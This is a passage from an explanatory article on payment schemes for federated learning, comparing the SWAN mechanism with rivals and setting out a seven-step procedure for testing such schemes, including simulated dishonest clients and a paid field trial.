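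SWAN also produced a higher total benefit than two rival mechanisms that did allow sales. One was based on clients' changing expectations of the model, and its results worsened quickly as costs rose. The other paid fixed rewards for training and attracted no participants when costs were high.

The percentages in the table depend heavily on how much clients value a better model. Li and colleagues set this value at 40/error¹⁶, so a 5% reduction in error makes the model worth 2.3 times as much. They report that other formulas lead to the same main conclusions. They also set costs in proportion to the amount of data instead of measuring them. The experiment on Raspberry Pis therefore tested training under realistic conditions, but not the decisions real owners would make.

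### A test procedure

An organiser can avoid most of these weaknesses by testing a scheme in seven steps:

1. **Use records from real devices.** Simulate phones with logs of when real ones were charging, connected and idle. Random dropouts would miss the fact that many phones become available at the same time each night.
2. **Link costs to data.** Give most of the dialect messages to expensive devices like D, then repeat the test with the costs shuffled among devices. The difference shows how much the scheme depends on this link.
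3. **Compare schemes at the same total budget.** Include a flat payment per round and a payment per example. Count the cost of checks and administration as well as rewards.
4. **Add liars.** Let one client at a time overstate its cost, halve its training, copy an update or quit. Include false reports about battery limits, since schemes such as FLORA rely on what owners declare. Then let clients collude, open extra accounts, or lose one auction to earn more in a later one. Compare each cheat's profit with what it would have earned honestly.
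5. **Give the server wrong estimates.** Design the menu for 25 D clients in 100, then test it with ten. Raise D's true cost from 8 cents to 9 and see whether D still joins.
6. **Report results by device class.** Show participation, surplus, false accusations and accuracy for each class. If the server wrongly accuses two clients in 100 and both are among the 25 like D, the overall rate is 2% but the rate for D is 8%.
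7. **Run a small trial with real money.** Assign owners at random to a flat payment or the new scheme, and record who joins, cheats or leaves.

The paid trial matters because simulated clients follow formulas researchers give them. Even in Luo and colleagues' test on Raspberry Pis, a formula determined how often each device joined. The trial should last at least several weeks, so that owners have time to see the effect on their batteries and data bills and to find ways of cheating that the organiser didn't simulate.
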